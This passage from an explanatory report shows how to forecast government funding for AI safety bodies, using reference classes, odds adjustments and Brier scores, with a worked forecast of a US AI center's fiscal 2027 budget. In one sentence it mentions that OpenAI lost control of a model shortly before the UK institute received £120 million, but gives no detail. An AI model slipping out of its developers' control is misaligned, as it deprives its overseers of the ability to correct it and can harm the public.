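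Cross-party support is a more useful signal after a change of government, when the new leaders have had a chance to cut the body and have chosen not to. Berry, Burden and Howell's study of 2,059 programs supports this fairly well, since it found that programs were most at risk when Congress's party makeup had changed a lot. The US center and the UK institute both kept their funding under a new party. But politicians can easily support a body in general terms. On October 13, 2026, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds urged the White House to make sure the center has the budget and expertise it needs, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. This support means more than most because Rounds sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, but the letter doesn't commit either senator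 to vote for any particular sum.

A founding law ranks low here because the sustained test covers only three budgets, and a law's protection matters more over decades. It also predicts early funding poorly, as it did for the Chemical Safety Board and ARPA-E. A bill that has only passed a committee is an even weaker signal. The US center's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

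A recent shock is the hardest signal to use. The UK institute's £120 million came three months after OpenAI lost control of a model, but most shocks don't happen just as a finance minister is preparing a budget. A shock can also make a cut more likely if the public blames the agency for it. Shocks affect requests much faster than they affect appropriations. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that on November 12, 2026, the administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control. A fault then grounded flights nationwide, and within five days of the first request the administration had raised it to $50.1 billion, though Congress had yet to decide whether to provide any of it.

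### A forecast in seven steps

1. **Define the outcome and the date.** Two people who disagree about AI policy should be able to agree on the answer. "Will the office be properly funded?" is too vague. "Will the joint statement for fiscal 2028 name at least $8 million for the office by September 30, 2028?" is clear enough.
2. **Choose a reference class**, which is a set of similar past cases, before looking at how they turned out.
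3. **Take its success rate.** Count the cases with unknown results separately.
4. **Adjust for signals**, including the ones that point the other way.
5. **Allow for a rare jump.** Even an unlikely large increase or cut should get more than 0%.
6. **State a probability** for every possible outcome, so that they add up to 100%.
7. **Score the forecast** after the date, and keep a note of the reasons behind it.

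The fourth step is easiest with odds. If 40% of similar offices passed the funded test, the odds of passing are 2 to 3. If offices that passed were twice as likely as offices that failed to have had support in both parties, finding that support doubles the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. A unanimous committee vote largely reflects the same support, so it should change the forecast only a little. Doubling the odds again, to 8 to 3 or 73%, would probably be a mistake.

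### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened, so lower scores are better. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

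Squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. Suppose three forecasters each predict whether ten offices will get funded, and seven of the offices do:

| Probability given to every office | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 × 0.25, divided by 10 | 0.25 |
| 70% | (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49), divided by 10 | 0.21 |
| 100% | (7 × 0 + 3 × 1), divided by 10 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who was certain about every office was right about seven of them but still did worse than the one who said 50% every time.

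For a question with three or more possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared differences for all the answers, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

### Forecasting the US center's fiscal 2027 budget

This forecast, as of December 6, 2026, is about how much money Congress will identify for the US center for fiscal 2027. The possible answers are $11 million or less, more than $11 million and up to $28 million, and more than $28 million. The probabilities below are illustrative judgments, and another careful forecaster could reach different ones.

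The answer will be the sum in the joint statement that accompanies the final spending act, and "up to $20 million" will count as $20 million. If Congress funds the center through a full-year continuing resolution, the answer will be last year's $10 million plus any exception for the center. If a final act comes with no named sum, the answer will be the figure in NIST's budget table. The deadline is September 30, 2027, when the fiscal year ends.

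These boundaries avoid a dispute over last year's figure, because Congress's $10 million and NIST's $11.0 million both fall in the lowest range. The administration's full request of $28.0 million, listed in Gates and Szakal's table, falls in the middle range, so only a larger sum could fall in the highest.

**Reference class and success rate.** Anderson and Harbridge's subaccounts are the closest match in size. About 53% of their yearly changes were larger than 10%, counting both increases and cuts. Assuming three fifths of those larger changes were increases, the chance of more than $11 million is 32%. Exceeding $28 million would take an increase of more than 180%. About one in 40 yearly changes in Jones and Baumgartner's much larger spending categories exceeded 130%, and small budget lines change more, so 4% is a reasonable guess. That leaves 28% for the middle range and 68% for the lowest.

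The best reason to expect an increase is that the administration asked for one while cutting most of NIST. The center also has supporters in both parties, and Congress has had time to react to the summer's AI incidents. The House will have a Democratic majority from January 3, so the bill that cut NIST's laboratories by 14% may no longer reflect the House's position.

There are also reasons for doubt. The request to expand NIST's AI work for fiscal 2025 failed, and the center has no permanent director to argue for it. In September, President Trump asked AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact with "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News, which suggests the White House may not fight for a government tester. In this forecast, the signals together double the odds of more than $11 million, raising the chance from 32% to 48%.

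Dividing that 48% in the same proportion as before gives 42% for the middle range and 6% for the highest. The House is about to change hands, which tends to widen the spread of small budget changes, so it makes sense to move two points from the middle range to the highest. Obernolte's figure of $100 million a year is already in circulation, although he said in June that the right amount would be clearer once his bill was ready for a full House vote, according to Roll Call.

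All of this assumes that Congress finishes a regular spending bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first step toward combining another stopgap with the defense policy bill. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Rounds as expecting a stopgap until February or March. The White House has suggested March 31. Its list of exceptions for the stopgap includes missile defense and wildfires, but Trapnell mentions no exception for AI testing.

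The next Congress would then have to write the final bill halfway through the fiscal year. In March 2025, also soon after an election changed who was in power, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead. It has passed 16 such resolutions since fiscal 1977, not all of them covering every bill, so a 30% chance of another one covering the center seems reasonable. If that happens, the center would almost certainly get $10 million again.

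| Step | Up to $11 million | Above $11 million, up to $28 million | Above $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| After the signals | 52% | 42% | 6% |
| After allowing for a rare jump | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| If there is a full-year continuing resolution | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| **Final forecast** | **65%** | **29%** | **6%** |

The last row weights the regular-bill forecast at 70% and the continuing-resolution forecast at 30%. For the lowest range, this is 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 65%.

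Doubling the odds is the least certain step. The chance of $11 million or less would be 76% if the signals had no effect and about 58% if they tripled the odds. The lowest range is the most likely in either case, but a forecaster who trusts the signals more should give an increase a much higher chance.

The forecast would change most if Congress extended stopgap funding through September without an exception for the center. The chance of $11 million or less would then rise from 65% to about 99%. If the House and Senate committees' reports both included a sum near $28 million for the center, the forecast would shift nearly as much in the other direction, and the chance of the middle range would rise to about 60%. The forecast above does not account for any sum for the center in those reports, so a forecaster should check them first.

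Here is how the forecast would score, compared with two simpler ones:

| Forecast | Score if up to $11 million | Score if above $11 million, up to $28 million | Score if above $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 29% and 6% | 0.21 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| One third for each range | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100% for up to $11 million | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the 65%, 29% and 6% are right, this forecast should score about 0.49 on average, compared with 0.67 for the even split and 0.70 for the forecast that was certain of $10 million. But the certain forecast would still score best if the center gets $10 million, the most likely result, so one score can't show who reasoned well.

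### How well do forecasters do?

Published forecasts of a single AI agency's budget are very hard to find. Prediction markets mostly cover events that many people follow, such as elections and government shutdowns. A market on when Congress will pass a spending bill could still help with one step of the forecast above, estimating the chance of a full-year continuing resolution, which is set there at 30%.

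The Congressional Budget Office's baseline is the closest thing to an official forecast. For programs that Congress funds every year, CBO generally takes the latest appropriation and adds inflation. It has to follow this rule so that Congress can measure the effect of new bills, and doesn't mean the result as a prediction. The baseline is still a good benchmark, because a forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than this simple rule.

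Experts have often failed to beat rules this simple. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over almost two decades. Many questions were about whether something would stay about the same, go up or go down. The experts as a group did worse than if they had given each outcome the same probability, and simple statistical rules that extended recent trends did better than the best of them. This favors starting from last year's sum. But the questions covered politics and economics around the world, so the results don't show how well a budget specialist would do on a single agency.

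Training in forecasting methods seems to help. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Some participants received less than an hour of training, which included how to use reference classes. Their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained participants. This is good evidence because the tournament had a control group, but the improvement is modest.

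Forecasting whether a bill becomes law is easier in one way, because most bills fail. John Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017) covers nearly 70,000 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513, or about 3.6%, became law. Giving every bill a 3.6% chance would have earned a Brier score of about 0.035. That looks excellent but takes no skill, so Brier scores are comparable only between forecasts on the same questions.

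Nay trained a computer model on bills from earlier Congresses and used it to predict the fate of bills in later ones. Facts such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party were better predictors than the text when a bill was first introduced, but the text was the better predictor when the model used the latest version of each bill. Budgets may follow the same pattern, with supporters most informative early on and the wording more informative later. That is one reason the ranks change in the table of signals.

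Research on official budget forecasts mostly concerns national totals. Jeffrey Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied 33 countries and found that governments tended to forecast healthier budgets than they got, especially when forecasting three years ahead. If a government has less money than it planned, the later years of a multi-year funding commitment are at greater risk than the first.

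### Few cases, and related ones

Finding out whether this method works for AI bodies would take a long time. Suppose each body really has a 70% chance of being funded, one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 50%. The better forecaster's expected average score is only 0.04 lower, and luck can easily hide a difference that small. It would take about 84 independent forecasts for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, and governments have founded far fewer AI safety bodies than that.

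The outcomes for those bodies are also not independent. Several governments announced theirs around the same summits, and one serious AI accident could raise many of their budgets at once. If the outcomes in ten countries have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 2.7 independent cases (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). A forecaster who is right about ten institutes in the same year may therefore have correctly judged only a single shared factor, such as the public's mood.

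The choice of reference class made little difference to the starting point for the US center. Using whole agencies instead of subaccounts would have given a 72% chance of $11 million or less. The center's own record of two unchanged budgets gives 75%, if we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to avoid certainty after two cases. The choice matters far more for other questions, such as whether an agency will end within ten years. Kaufman's data give a 3% chance of that, while Lewis's give 33%. When reasonable classes give such different results, it is better to report both than to choose the more convenient one.

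Some bodies also become hard to trace when they change their names, merge with other offices or stop publishing. A researcher who searches for AI institutes a few years later will therefore mostly find the ones that did well. Suppose governments announced 20 bodies, of which 8 passed the funded test, 4 failed and 8 can't be traced. The success rate among the known cases is 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The best protection against this bias is to list every body on the day a government announces it and follow each one under whatever name it later uses, much as Lewis did with the agencies in the government's official directory.
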